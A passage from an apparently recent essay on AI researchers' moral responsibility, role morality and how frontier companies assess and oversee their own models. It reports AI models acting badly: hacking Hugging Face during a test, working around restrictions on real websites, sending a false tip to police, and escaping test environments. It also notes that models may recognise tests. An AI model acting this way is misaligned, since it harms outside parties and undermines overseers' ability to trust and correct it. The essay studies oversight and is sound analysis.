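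One refusal can also influence others. *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), Pomona College's lecture notes on Glover's essay, uses his term "spirals" for cases where an action seems to make no difference but makes some. Coxon evidently hoped to start such a spiral. He asked other researchers whether they should keep working "because 'it's happening anyway'" or use the moment to call for different conditions. The two colleagues who publicly backed his warning kept their jobs.

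### The case for joining and the case for leaving

Amodei argues that joining the race can be justified even if Anthropic doesn't win it. He calls his strategy a "race to the top", in which a company shows that responsible practices are possible and then uses market pressure to spread them. For example, when someone accepts a job at Anthropic because of a safety practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says once a few candidates have done this, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He also says Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission.

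This is the best version of the argument, because it doesn't require the company to be right about its chances of leading, and outsiders can check some of it. Anthropic published a safety framework in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind did the same within a year. That fits Amodei's account, although the British government was also asking companies for such policies at the time. But weaker practices may spread too. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous limits, and that some cited their competitors as a reason.

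Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence while also racing to the top, and so encourages its rivals to do both. Amodei himself says that the strategy still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead, though less powerfully. This weakens the case for being first, but it doesn't show that Anthropic should close.

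A safety researcher has further reasons to join an AI company. She can study models that outsiders never see, and the people building them may take her worries more seriously if they work with her every day. If she leaves, the company loses one of the people most likely to object.

Coxon's case for leaving is strongest for people who do the kind of work he did. His work on pretraining made models more capable, so he had less reason than a safety researcher to think his job made the world safer. By resigning, he stopped contributing a scarce skill to the race and became free to criticise both his former employers. His warning also got far more attention than most warnings from people who never worked at an AI company. But he could do this only once, while someone who stays can object to one decision after another.

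Some people would refuse the work even if refusing made things slightly worse. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams described George, a chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons but could get a job researching them through an old colleague. If George refuses, the job will go to someone who would pursue the research more eagerly. Williams objected that people who look only at the consequences will think George should obviously accept, which ignores how important his convictions are to his life. Glover discussed a similar idea as the "Solzhenitsyn principle", after the Russian novelist's view that lies may come into the world, but not through him.

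George's wish to avoid taking part himself looks like a weak reason to let more people die, and it would be hard to defend to someone whose life he could have saved. But refusing has a practical advantage when people's estimates are unreliable. Almost anyone at an AI company can point to a less careful rival, so a researcher who rejects that excuse avoids taking on dangerous work because of a biased comparison.

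### What the calls for pacing imply

In January 2026, Amodei called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". By September he wrote that "we must slow the pace". He still thinks that stopping or pausing is neither possible nor desirable, so he accepts the first step of the argument. But he now thinks people can influence when the technology arrives, which makes it harder to excuse work that makes it arrive sooner.

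In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) objects to any slowdown on the grounds that it would benefit China. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei answers that there are other ways to restrain China and that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. That answer is consistent with fearing a Chinese lead only if the slowdown is shorter than the American lead. If the lead is nine months, American companies could spend an extra six months on safety and still finish first. It would then be hard for their staff to blame China for a rushed release.

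Successful coordination would also weaken the second step. If new rules cut the rivals' risk from 20% to 12%, the careful company's benefit in the worked example would fall to only 0.6 points. Researchers could also study the most powerful models and catch mistakes without helping to build the models, if every frontier company gave outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Amodei has proposed this, and Anthropic has begun giving evaluators such access.

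So far, most promises to slow down depend on what others do. In July, the Future of Life Institute noted that Anthropic, OpenAI and the chief executive of Google DeepMind all supported the option of a slowdown or pause, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on terms everyone could verify. None offered to go first. OpenAI and Anthropic have since both paused some training to investigate what their models had done, which shows that a company can stop some of its work alone for a while. But Nolan reported that OpenAI began training a much more powerful model on 28 August.

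Axios described the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company would do better by racing even if it knew that all the others would slow down. The companies' leaders say they would rather slow down if the others do too, which would make it the more hopeful case that game theorists call an assurance game. If they mean it, inspections to confirm that everyone is keeping to an agreement might be enough. If they don't, perhaps because investors would punish any company that gave up revenue, the agreement would also need penalties large enough to make racing unprofitable. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei's company was winning the race when he proposed slowing it. The leading company may find it easy to support a slowdown that preserves its lead, so a better test of its sincerity would be whether it still supports one that lets its rivals catch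 up.

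## Does a professional role limit what a researcher must answer for?

A researcher who doubts that a rival would cause more harm may still say that judging the danger isn't her job. That can be a good excuse if someone else really makes the decision, with enough information and power to make it well. But it is much harder to see how her role could excuse her from saying what she knows.

### The defence lawyer

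Philosophers use "role morality" to mean the duties and permissions that come with a job or social position. In *Philosophical Legal Ethics*, Luban and Wendel (2017) trace the modern debate to lawyers. They quote the historian Macaulay, who wondered how a lawyer in a wig could do for a guinea what he would otherwise think it "wicked and infamous to do for an empire".

A defence lawyer whose client is probably guilty is allowed to keep his secrets, try to get him acquitted and cast doubt on a witness who she thinks is telling the truth. It would be wrong for a neighbour to do the same. On the traditional view of her role, the lawyer must pursue her client's lawful interests without taking a position on whether his aims are good, and she bears no moral blame for helping him.

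In 1975 the philosopher and civil rights lawyer Richard Wasserstrom asked whether lawyers' professional role makes them "at best systematically amoral". He worried about their "required indifference" to consequences that would matter a great deal in any other context (quoted in Lee, 2010, *Roles and Moral Irrelevance*). According to the MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes *Session 25 Wasserstrom, “Lawyers as Professionals”*, he put the burden of proof on anyone who claims that a role excuses this indifference. He thought criminal defence lawyers could meet it, because prison is so serious, the state has far more resources than the accused, and a trial is a contest between two sides. He doubted that these reasons applied to a lawyer who helps a rich client exploit a tax loophole. He also feared that years of setting moral questions aside would weaken a person's ability to notice them.

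Another of Wasserstrom's examples was the scientist, whose role is to "expand the limits of human knowledge" whatever others do with it. A defence lawyer's best excuse for ignoring the case against her client is that a prosecutor is paid to make it, and a judge and jury hear both sides. Without a prosecutor, her one-sidedness would just produce wrong verdicts. Scientists lack this excuse, because few laboratories employ anyone to argue that a project shouldn't go ahead.

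### What it takes to justify a role

In *Lawyers and Justice* (1988), the philosopher David Luban proposed a test for anyone who appeals to a role to excuse an act. They must show that the institution is good, that it needs the role, that the role needs the duty, and that the duty requires this particular act. The excuse fails if any of these four claims does. In *The Inevitability of Conscience* (2008), Luban treats a professional duty as only a presumption even when all four claims hold, so a serious enough moral reason can defeat it.

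Luban applies this test to a lawsuit over the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that caused infections and left thousands of women sterile. The manufacturer's lawyers asked the women who sued about their sexual habits and the names of their partners, supposedly to find other causes of infection. The judge allowed it, and many women dropped their cases. The best argument for having opposing lawyers is that the court hears both sides, so a tactic designed to scare one side away fails the test because it undermines the reason for having opposing lawyers.

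The lawyers could say that they were only taking depositions. Applbaum (2000) attacks this sort of reply in *Ethics for Adversaries*, which begins with Charles-Henri Sanson, the executioner of Paris. Sanson worked for Louis XVI, then executed him, and went on to serve each faction of the Revolution against the one it had defeated. He could have given the same professional defence every time. Luban borrows another of Applbaum's examples, a baseball player who hits a home run through a neighbour's window. The player has still broken a window, and the rules of baseball don't excuse him from paying for it.

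Applbaum had also suggested that lawyers are serial liars, and in *Are Lawyers Liars?* he reports that good lawyers replied with some indignation that he had misdescribed their work. They have a point, since everyone in a courtroom knows what an advocate is there to do. A role can change what an act counts as. Luban and Wendel give the example of a knife, which maims in a street fight and heals in an operating theatre. But the surgeon's training, the diagnosis and the patient's consent make the difference, not her title, and anyone can check whether all three are present.

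### Three excuses at an AI company

The same kind of check works for the excuses AI researchers give. "I do research, others decide on release" is a valid excuse only if those others hear the bad results as well as the good ones, can say no, and decide before the dangerous step, which is often not the release. OpenAI's models hacked into Hugging Face during a test, so no decision about releasing them to customers would have prevented it. For a researcher who trains powerful models, the excuse therefore holds only if someone also reviews the training and testing. It doesn't hold for a researcher who publishes a method, because she has released it herself.

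The excuse "the safety team handles that" works only if the team checks for the harm in question and can stop the work. Even then, it excuses less than people tend to assume. By Luban's third link, a researcher would have to show that her role requires her not to think about the harm. A defence lawyer can argue this, because she would represent her client badly if she kept weighing his guilt. But an engineer can tell the safety team about a strange result without doing her own job any worse. The team's existence can excuse her from running the safety tests, but she is still responsible for passing on what she has seen, because the team may have no other way of learning it.

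In principle, the best of these excuses is "policy is for governments". Defenders of the lawyer's role argue that if lawyers replaced the law with their own opinions, the result would be an "oligarchy of lawyers", and nobody elected AI researchers either. But the excuse holds only if the government understands the technology well enough to regulate it, has the legal power to do so, and can act before the harm happens, and if the company isn't trying to stop it from acting. Staff whose employer lobbies against a law can't treat the absence of that law as society's considered judgment. The employees who signed the July 2026 letter evidently thought the US government wasn't ready, since they asked it to support work on tools for slowing AI down. Their request was consistent with leaving policy to governments, because they told the government what it needed to know and left the decision to it.

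### How responsible employees can make an irresponsible company

All three excuses depend on an organisation combining what its members know. *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* (Kovarik, 2025) explains how an organisation can fail to do this, even if everyone in it is decent.

Suppose an AI company must choose between a 10% chance of destroying the world, with no gain if the world survives, and a certain loss of 20% of its market share. For a company that follows only its financial interests, the end of the world is no worse than bankruptcy. The gamble costs it 10% of its value on average and the safe option costs about 20%, so it gambles. Kovarik argues that this could happen even if every employee would prefer to lose the market share.

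Hiring is one way a company can end up with staff who underestimate the risk of their work. Suppose the true risk is 10%, and qualified people's estimates are spread evenly between 0% and 20%. If only those who put it below 5% take the job, the average estimate among the staff will be 2.5%. The staff will sincerely think the risk is acceptable, though none of them has changed their mind.

Information can also be split between teams. If recognising a danger takes three facts, and three teams that rarely talk each know only one of them, nobody may recognise it. Each team could then truthfully say that nothing in its own work looked alarming.

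The last mechanism is that a company can dismiss or sideline whoever objects and find someone more compliant, which makes objecting look pointless unless many people do it together. Kovarik doesn't think objecting alone is futile, because the company still loses time and probably ends up with someone less skilled.

These habits can arise without anyone planning them, because the companies that grow may simply be the ones that drifted into them. Kovarik offers the list to show what is possible, not to describe any real company, and says that for all he knows, the overall effect inside AI companies could be to encourage responsible behaviour.

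In the replies, leogao, a commenter who works at OpenAI, thought that selective hiring was "very real", since many people who worry about extinction refuse to join the company and many who do join become stressed and leave. But leogao didn't think compartmentalization explained much, because teams in any big company fail to talk to each other and hearing about one another's work rarely changes how worried people are. According to leogao, people usually weren't fired for caring about extinction. Apart from one complicated case, they felt sidelined and left. The same commenter said that safety work gets much more support if it also makes models more capable or prevents an embarrassing failure in a current product. That is a reason to ask, before relying on a safety team, which dangers it has the resources to study.

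Leogao also guessed that the vast majority of people at OpenAI didn't take the risk of extinction seriously, which fits Jacob Coxon's later remark that many there had not internalised the stakes. Another reader was astonished that colleagues who saw the same evidence every day could disagree so much without trying to settle their differences. Leogao thought this was normal because most people see their job as just a job. If so, Kovarik's puzzle about a company overriding its worried staff may apply to fewer people than the essay suggests.

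One reader raised a different objection, that many employees aren't being overridden at all, because they accept the argument about less careful rivals. The reader considered this at least as important as Kovarik's mechanisms. Evidence is also a problem, because if a study found no bias in a company's hiring, a critic could always propose a subtler bias, such as a vague preference for "culture fit". Kovarik accepts that this could turn into a witch hunt.

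### Who answers for what many people did

If a company like this caused a disaster, it would be hard to say who was to blame. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the problem of many hands. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), he proposed asking whether each person's act or omission helped to cause the outcome, and whether she acted without ignorance or compulsion. He rejected the usual answers of blaming whoever is in charge or blaming the organisation as a whole.

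Replaceability makes it harder to say who caused a harm. If "someone else would have done it" excuses one person, it excuses the someone else too, and then nobody is responsible. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary for the harm had no other sufficient act been present. In the case of a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, the exposure at any two was enough to kill. Each mine helped to cause the death by this standard, because its exposure would have been necessary if there had been only one other mine.

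Thompson also advises describing outcomes narrowly. Perhaps no individual caused "the environmental harm from the Gulf oil spill", but particular people failed to take the usual precautions when drilling the well. Similarly, perhaps nobody at an AI company is responsible for "the AI race", but a manager who cuts a test from three weeks to one is responsible for that decision.

He also rejects ignorance as an excuse when someone avoided finding out, or should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely. An executive who rewards speed can be answerable for a skipped safety check even if she didn't foresee exactly which one her staff would skip.

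Even so, Thompson thinks that the damage from a large disaster can exceed all that individuals can fairly answer for. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, think such claims of a shortfall are made too hastily. Thompson's remedy doesn't depend on who is right. He would make named people responsible for overseeing how the organisation works and fixing its faults, so that if it fails again, everyone knows whose job it was. These people should be both independent and well informed, which is difficult because people often learn what is going on from friends inside the organisation.

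Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, would still investigate individuals. He criticises the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 for writing that "information was not shared" without identifying who failed to share it. Readers of the report therefore couldn't tell which jobs needed to be redesigned.

### Why responsibility doesn't come in equal shares

Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that it is a mistake to solve the problem of many hands by dividing responsibility equally, so that each of 1,000 people who contributed to a harm answers for a thousandth of it. In one of his examples, which Philosophy Now retells, four people can together save 100 lives, but only if all four take part. One of them could instead save 50 other people alone. If she counted only her equal share of the joint rescue, which is 25 lives, she would leave, and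 50 people would be saved instead of 100.

In the opposite case, four rescuers are already enough. A fifth who joined them could claim 20 lives as her share, but she would have saved nobody. She should go wherever she can save even a few people.

What matters in both cases is the difference she makes, and the differences that individuals make need not add up to the total. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* gives the example of a speaker who wins a debate by two judges' votes to one. Either judge who voted for the speaker could have reversed the result, and so could the speaker, so each of the three made the whole difference. Similarly, if a dangerous fault reaches the public only because a tester, a reviewer and a manager all missed it, any of them could have stopped it, so none of them can claim to be only a third responsible.

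The earlier figure of 40,000 expected deaths per researcher was an equal share of this kind, with 40 million deaths divided among 1,000 people. Measured instead by the difference she made, a researcher's figure is 40 million if the company could not have built its models without her, and close to zero if someone just as good would have taken her job.

Parfit thought that an act could be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it makes no difference by itself. He also thought that an act could be wrong because it spreads harm over a great many people, even if each victim's share is too small to notice. Shrader-Frechette (1987) finds Parfit's three main arguments on imperceptible harms "highly questionable" but agrees with the conclusion. An AI researcher could also reject the arguments and still have no good reason to treat a small contribution to harm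 as zero.

### Rotblat and Oppenheimer

Two physicists who worked on the atomic bomb have come to represent opposite views of the scientist's role. Holdren writes in *Retrospective* that Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds. J. Robert Oppenheimer ran its laboratory at Los Alamos and said that scientists should find out what is possible and hand the results to society. The contrast is less clear in what the two men wrote and said.

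Rotblat joined because he feared a German bomb and thought the Allies needed one to deter Hitler from using it. By his own account, in the biography *Joseph Rotblat*, he came to doubt that the Germans could succeed but kept working in case they found a shortcut. Near the end of 1944 he learned that they had given up and decided that his presence "was no longer justified". Unlike most of his colleagues, he then left the project, and he went back to England. Many people at AI companies also take part in their work because they fear a dangerous rival.

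Pugwash History's *Rotblat* (2009) describes what happened when Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project. Security officers had a thick file that accused him of being a spy, and his belongings disappeared on the train journey home. According to an interview summary in the online archive Digital Commonwealth, the American authorities nearly stopped him from leaving. They also told him not to discuss his reasons with anyone. In a 1985 article, he recalled that most scientists on the project had been content to let others decide how to use their work.

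Oppenheimer defended that attitude in a speech at Los Alamos on 2 November 1945. He said a scientist believes it is good to "turn over to mankind at large the greatest possible power", for mankind to use according to its own values. But mankind at large had not been able to decide anything, because the project was secret until the United States bombed Hiroshima. A handful of officials had made the choice. By the standard for "policy is for governments", leaving the decision to the public was a weak excuse, and leaving it to the public's representatives was only somewhat better, since most of Congress didn't know about the bomb either.

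Oppenheimer didn't keep to the role himself. In June 1945 he and three other physicists advised the government that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use" of the bomb. In the same report they wrote that scientists had "no claim to special competence" in the political, social and military problems it raised. Someone who recommends how to use a weapon can't also say that its use is up to others. In 1949 he advised against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. People who quote the Los Alamos speech in defence of a narrow role also tend to leave out his statement that scientists must be willing to take the consequences of spreading knowledge.

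### Deciding and reporting

There is still a good case for limiting what researchers must answer for. Nobody can train a model, test it for every danger, write the law and negotiate with China, and a company in which everyone tried would do all of it badly. People who act on their private judgement can also do damage. Daniel Bibb, a New York prosecutor, spent two years investigating a murder case and concluded that the defendants were innocent. When his superiors told him to oppose them in court anyway, he quietly helped their lawyers to win. Simon (2015) reports an objection from the legal scholar Bradley Wendel, who argues that the decision belonged to Bibb's superiors because they had "presumably" considered all the evidence. Simon agrees that lawyers aren't routinely entitled to act on their own view of a case. Wendel's objection would be strong if the superiors had really listened to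 Bibb, but Wendel only presumes that they considered the evidence.

The danger grows with the number of people who might act. Suppose that an AI project is safe, and that each of 100 researchers has a 2% chance of wrongly concluding that it will be a disaster. If any one of them would sabotage it on that basis, and their errors are independent, the chance that somebody does is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

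Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse, and it is a good reason not to let each researcher override everyone else. Resigning, as Rotblat did, is much less risky because it leaves the decision with other people.

But the same numbers are also a reason to report concerns. If all 100 researchers tell a reviewer what they think, the reviewer will hear two false alarms and 98 people who disagree, and can look into it. If the project is dangerous and 40 people say so, the reviewer learns something that no single researcher knew. An honest report can be wrong without doing much harm, and decision-makers need honest reports to decide well.

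A role can excuse a researcher from making a decision, but not from forming and reporting an honest estimate of the risks. She is more like a forensic scientist than a defence lawyer. A forensic scientist doesn't choose the verdict, and he shouldn't tamper with a sample because he thinks he knows who committed the crime. But he must report what the test found, even if it hurts the side that called him, because the court may have no other way to find out.

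A researcher's duty to assess the risks of her work extends only to what she is in a position to know. If she studies how models deceive people, she should be able to say which kinds of deception her test misses, how sure she is, and whether she thinks her project makes the problem better or worse, but she needn't estimate the probability of human extinction. She can't escape the duty by deliberately avoiding these questions.

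Speaking openly may influence colleagues as well as managers. Luban cites Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which an experimenter told people to give a stranger what they believed were dangerous electric shocks. About 63% obeyed to the end. That rose to 90% when a partner went along without complaint, and fell to 10% when a partner refused. The experiments took place in a laboratory rather than a workplace, and some participants later said they had doubted that the shocks were real, but the differences are very large. When Rotblat left the bomb project, he was ordered not to explain why, and that order may have affected the project more than his departure did.

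## How do AI companies assess their own models, and who checks the result?

At frontier AI companies, a few executives usually weigh what researchers report about a model's dangers and decide what to do. Outsiders can check the executives' conclusions only as far as the company allows.

The executives work from a safety framework, the company's published rules on which model capabilities trigger which tests and safeguards. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, traces the idea to its own 2023 proposal and lists twelve companies that have adopted such a framework. The frameworks began as voluntary promises, but lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since built on them, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out.

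### Anthropic's process, step by step

Anthropic's current policy, which took effect in July 2026, names four dangers to assess: help with making known kinds of chemical or biological weapon, help with inventing new kinds, sabotage by misaligned models, and the automation of research, above all AI research. The company chooses which dangers to include, so even a scrupulous assessment could miss one that isn't on the list. Cyberattacks are not on it, although OpenAI has a threshold for them and says its newest models have crossed it.

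The next step is to set a threshold for each danger. A model crosses the higher of the two biology thresholds if a well-funded team could use it to make a weapon at least as destructive as COVID-19 without recruiting one of the few hundred leading specialists the team would otherwise need. The baseline is a world with no AI models better than the best of 2023, so it doesn't rise with each release.

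A model crosses Anthropic's threshold for AI research if it could replace all of the company's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. If effective computing power (which counts better algorithms as well as more chips) grows 9-fold in a normal year, it grows 81-fold in a year at double speed. To apply the second test, Anthropic has to estimate how much growth a normal year would have brought.

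Staff then test the model, and the result depends on how hard they try to bring out its abilities. In a 2024 review of its own compliance, Anthropic found that some tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model try several times and keeping the best answer, but judged the resulting risk to be minimal. That same year, it stopped relying on tests named in advance and began asking staff to argue that a model was far enough below each threshold. It said fixed tests could miss new dangers or set off false alarms. That reason is fair, but the change also gives staff more freedom to choose the evidence.

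Some results are ambiguous. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for AI research, but admitted that ruling this out took "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. When results are ambiguous, it is sensible to act as if the threshold might have been crossed, because the precaution then doesn't depend on a judgement that an interested party could easily get wrong.

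Anthropic's safety policy separates the safeguards it plans to use from stricter measures it recommends for the whole industry, which the company says it "cannot commit to following" alone. According to GovAI, earlier versions committed Anthropic to pause if its safeguards weren't ready. The current version promises a delay mainly if Anthropic has a clear lead with a model that can automate AI research, or if all its close rivals can show that their own models of this kind are safe. Anthropic decides whether either condition is met. It also has to explain why the benefits of its models justify the risks, and its staff and shareholders receive a good part of those benefits.

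Anthropic's experts draft a Risk Report every three to six months, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about the models. They tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects most of the board, after deciding. But the board and the Trust must also approve the report if the case for going ahead rests largely on marginal risk, the argument that rivals' models would be dangerous anyway. This is a good rule because bias is most likely in the comparison with rivals, but it applies only if the company acknowledges that it is relying on that comparison.

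### Who decides, who can object and who can move the line

| Company | Who decides | Who can object | Who changes the thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Staff, anonymously if they wish; the Trust, which can request an outside review | The same two people propose changes and the board approves them, after consulting the Trust |
| OpenAI | Company leadership | An internal advisory group; a board committee that oversees decisions | The company, which announced a rewrite in August 2026 |
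| Google DeepMind | Internal review bodies | Outside parties, where the company thinks it "required or appropriate" to involve them | The company, which has published four versions since May 2024 |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels. The company won't release a model that reaches "High" until it has sufficiently reduced the risk, and a model that reaches "Critical" needs safeguards even during development. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, recommends safeguards, but the leadership can reject its advice. It isn't clear from outside who does the underlying work. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a *Financial Times* report that in July OpenAI had disbanded its team for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes the report.

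Google DeepMind requires an internal body to approve a documented argument that a model is safe before its broad release, according to a summary by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms. Google (2026) calls the forum that approves its model releases "Launch Review". An analysis of the current framework, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, finds the governance section thin and says the company still relies on its own judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

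Anthropic publishes a log of its changes, which makes them easier to criticise. It revised the AI research threshold in April and July 2026 and the higher biology threshold in May. In July, it decided that progress at the usual pace would not count as "dramatic acceleration", even if AI tools were greatly speeding up research while other factors slowed it down. That makes sense if the purpose is to detect runaway progress, but it also means that AI could be doing a great deal of the company's research without reaching the threshold.

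A company can change a threshold without weakening it. To show that it didn't make the change for convenience, it could assess its next few models under both the old and new definitions and publish both results.

Companies do sometimes reach conclusions that look unwelcome. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that the company first said its Astra model might be at the Critical level for cyberattacks, and said after more tests that it was. Anthropic activated part of its policy just before it sold shares to the public, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), which summarises another *Financial Times* report. But OpenAI could still release Astra with stronger safeguards, and it is much easier for a company to accept a high rating that delays a product than one that cancels it.

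Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November so that safety and security could catch up. The company's policy lets it pause whenever it thinks fit. This discretion is useful, but the company can also decide for itself when to resume.

### What an outsider could verify

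Three assessments from the autumn of 2026 show how much outsiders have to take on trust.

In November, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 was below its higher biology threshold. The threshold is public, so anyone can ask whether Anthropic's published results support that conclusion. Anthropic had revised the threshold less than six months earlier, so they can also ask whether the model would have crossed the previous version. The direct test would be to see whether a well-funded team could use the model to build a new biological weapon, but nobody should run that test. Assessors instead have to test parts of the task and judge what the results imply about the whole task.

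Biomedical organisations can apply to use Mythos, so some independent biologists could compare its help on legitimate problems with help from a leading specialist. They still wouldn't see any results Anthropic had left out. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's judgement, but doubted that such tests would give warning of a sudden jump in ability.

The second case is *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, in which Anthropic reported on 9 October that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. One model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal. The police had marked the tip as spam but called the two months Anthropic took to detect and report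 it "unacceptable".

The owner of a website can check its records for an incident that Anthropic has reported, but nobody outside can tell how many incidents the company missed. With access to the company's logs, an outsider could estimate this by searching them separately. Suppose Anthropic finds 40 incidents, the outsider finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. The outsider has found half of Anthropic's incidents, so has probably found about half of all incidents:

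estimated total = (40 × 30) ÷ 20 = 60

The two lists contain 50 different incidents, so both searches probably missed about 10 others. The true number is likely higher, because both searches will tend to find the more conspicuous incidents.

The third case, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, use by employees and release to the public. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). This partly corrects a serious weakness in reviewing models only before release, because models can do harm earlier, as OpenAI's did when they hacked into Hugging Face during an internal test.

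OpenAI also said that it had held back some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Outsiders can't tell whether a model failed a safety review or was late for some other reason. It would help to know how many models the reviewers had sent back, and why. Employees can propose that OpenAI disclose an incident, but the Safety Advisory Group settles any disagreement, so the group that advises on safeguards also helps decide what the public learns when those safeguards fail.

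California has sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which, the state says, the company's AI agents escaped from test environments. The court may find out more, because courts can order companies to hand over internal records, though usually long after the event.

### Safety cases

OpenAI wants to base its reviews increasingly on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, about how risky something is. Regulators in aviation and nuclear power have long used them. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published by OpenAI in September 2026, calls for structured safety documents before the company continues any of its most advanced reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration and concedes that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aircraft.

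Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a similar structure. It supports its conclusion about misaligned models with eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that the company has thought of enough of the ways things could go wrong. The report also lists limitations, such as the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

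Laying out the argument this way lets critics challenge specific claims. This is useful because, by the formula for flawed safety arguments, the chance that a claim is wrong can matter far more than the argument's risk estimate.

A safety case can also entrench a bias. Kunda argues that people engaged in motivated reasoning try to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer, and someone writing a safety case has much the same task. In 2006, a British military aircraft called a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Engineers had finished a safety case for the Nimrod the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork. An AI company could guard against this by giving another team the same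 evidence and equal time to argue that the model is dangerous.

### Outside testing

The best-known outside tester is the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. On 1 December 2026, it reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The institute said this supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both. The test had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. The models' safeguards were also off, so the result doesn't show what an ordinary customer could do with them.

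OpenAI and the institute agreed on the rating, which is good evidence that it wasn't too high. Self-interest would more often lead a company to rate a danger too low, so outside tests are most useful where the company has judged the danger to be small. But a company could avoid embarrassment by inviting testers mainly where it already expects bad news.

The institute probably couldn't have run this test without OpenAI's cooperation, because customers can't switch off the safeguards. A company that supplies a model also influences which version testers see, how long they have and how early they start. The institute published its results about two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra went on sale, so the first customers couldn't read them before buying, though OpenAI may have seen them sooner.

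Anthropic's policy is more detailed about outside review of its Risk Reports. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in the company or close personal relationships with its staff. They see almost everything and publish their criticisms. But the policy requires a full review only if a report covers a model that has crossed the AI research threshold and the public version leaves out important information. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. The Trust can request a review at any other time, which is probably the more important safeguard.

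Legislation could make testers less dependent on invitations from AI companies. OpenAI says in a policy statement that it has endorsed two Californian bills, one on a system for independent safety assessments and the other on standards for AI auditors. Auditing standards alone wouldn't be enough, because a company allowed to choose its own auditor could pick a lenient one. Auditors would also need a legal right to see the models.

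### Evaluators inside the company

Amodei proposed giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. He now wants legislation to require it, and says that a White House accord has recommended similar steps to the whole industry. OpenAI began a pilot on 16 November with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out rules on resolving disputes, declaring conflicts of interest and publishing results.

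Evaluators like these could answer many of the questions that outsiders can't. They could see the tests a company left out of its report, search the logs for missed incidents, and ask staff whether a safety review delayed a product. They could also compare colleagues' criticisms of a draft with the version the chief executive approved.

One objection is that people who work in a company every day may start to think like its staff. Something like this happened in banking. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked finance professor David Beim to review its supervision of banks. His 2009 report described supervisors who had become too deferential to the banks they oversaw, and one employee told him this could begin within three weeks. The US nuclear regulator limits the problem by moving resident inspectors to another plant after at most seven years. OpenAI's pilot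 has cooling-off periods, which could discourage evaluators from going easy on a company that might hire them.

Companies may also worry that every extra person with full access could leak a training method to a rival or make it easier for a foreign government to steal a model. That risk is a reason to vet evaluators and have them work on site, as OpenAI does, but a company already takes the same risk with each of its thousands of employees.

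Disagreements between evaluators and executives are a harder problem. A company can ignore evaluators who only advise, while still advertising that it has them. But letting evaluators stop a release would give a lot of power to a few unelected people, who will also make mistakes. It seems best to start by giving evaluators a right to publish their disagreement. Customers, investors and regulators could then react without evaluators having a veto, but only if the company can't delay publication until after the release.

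### Procedures against bias

Staff make most of the judgements in a risk assessment before any outsider sees it. They can make these judgements less vulnerable to bias with some procedures that take fairly little effort, although nearly all the evidence for these procedures comes from fields other than AI.

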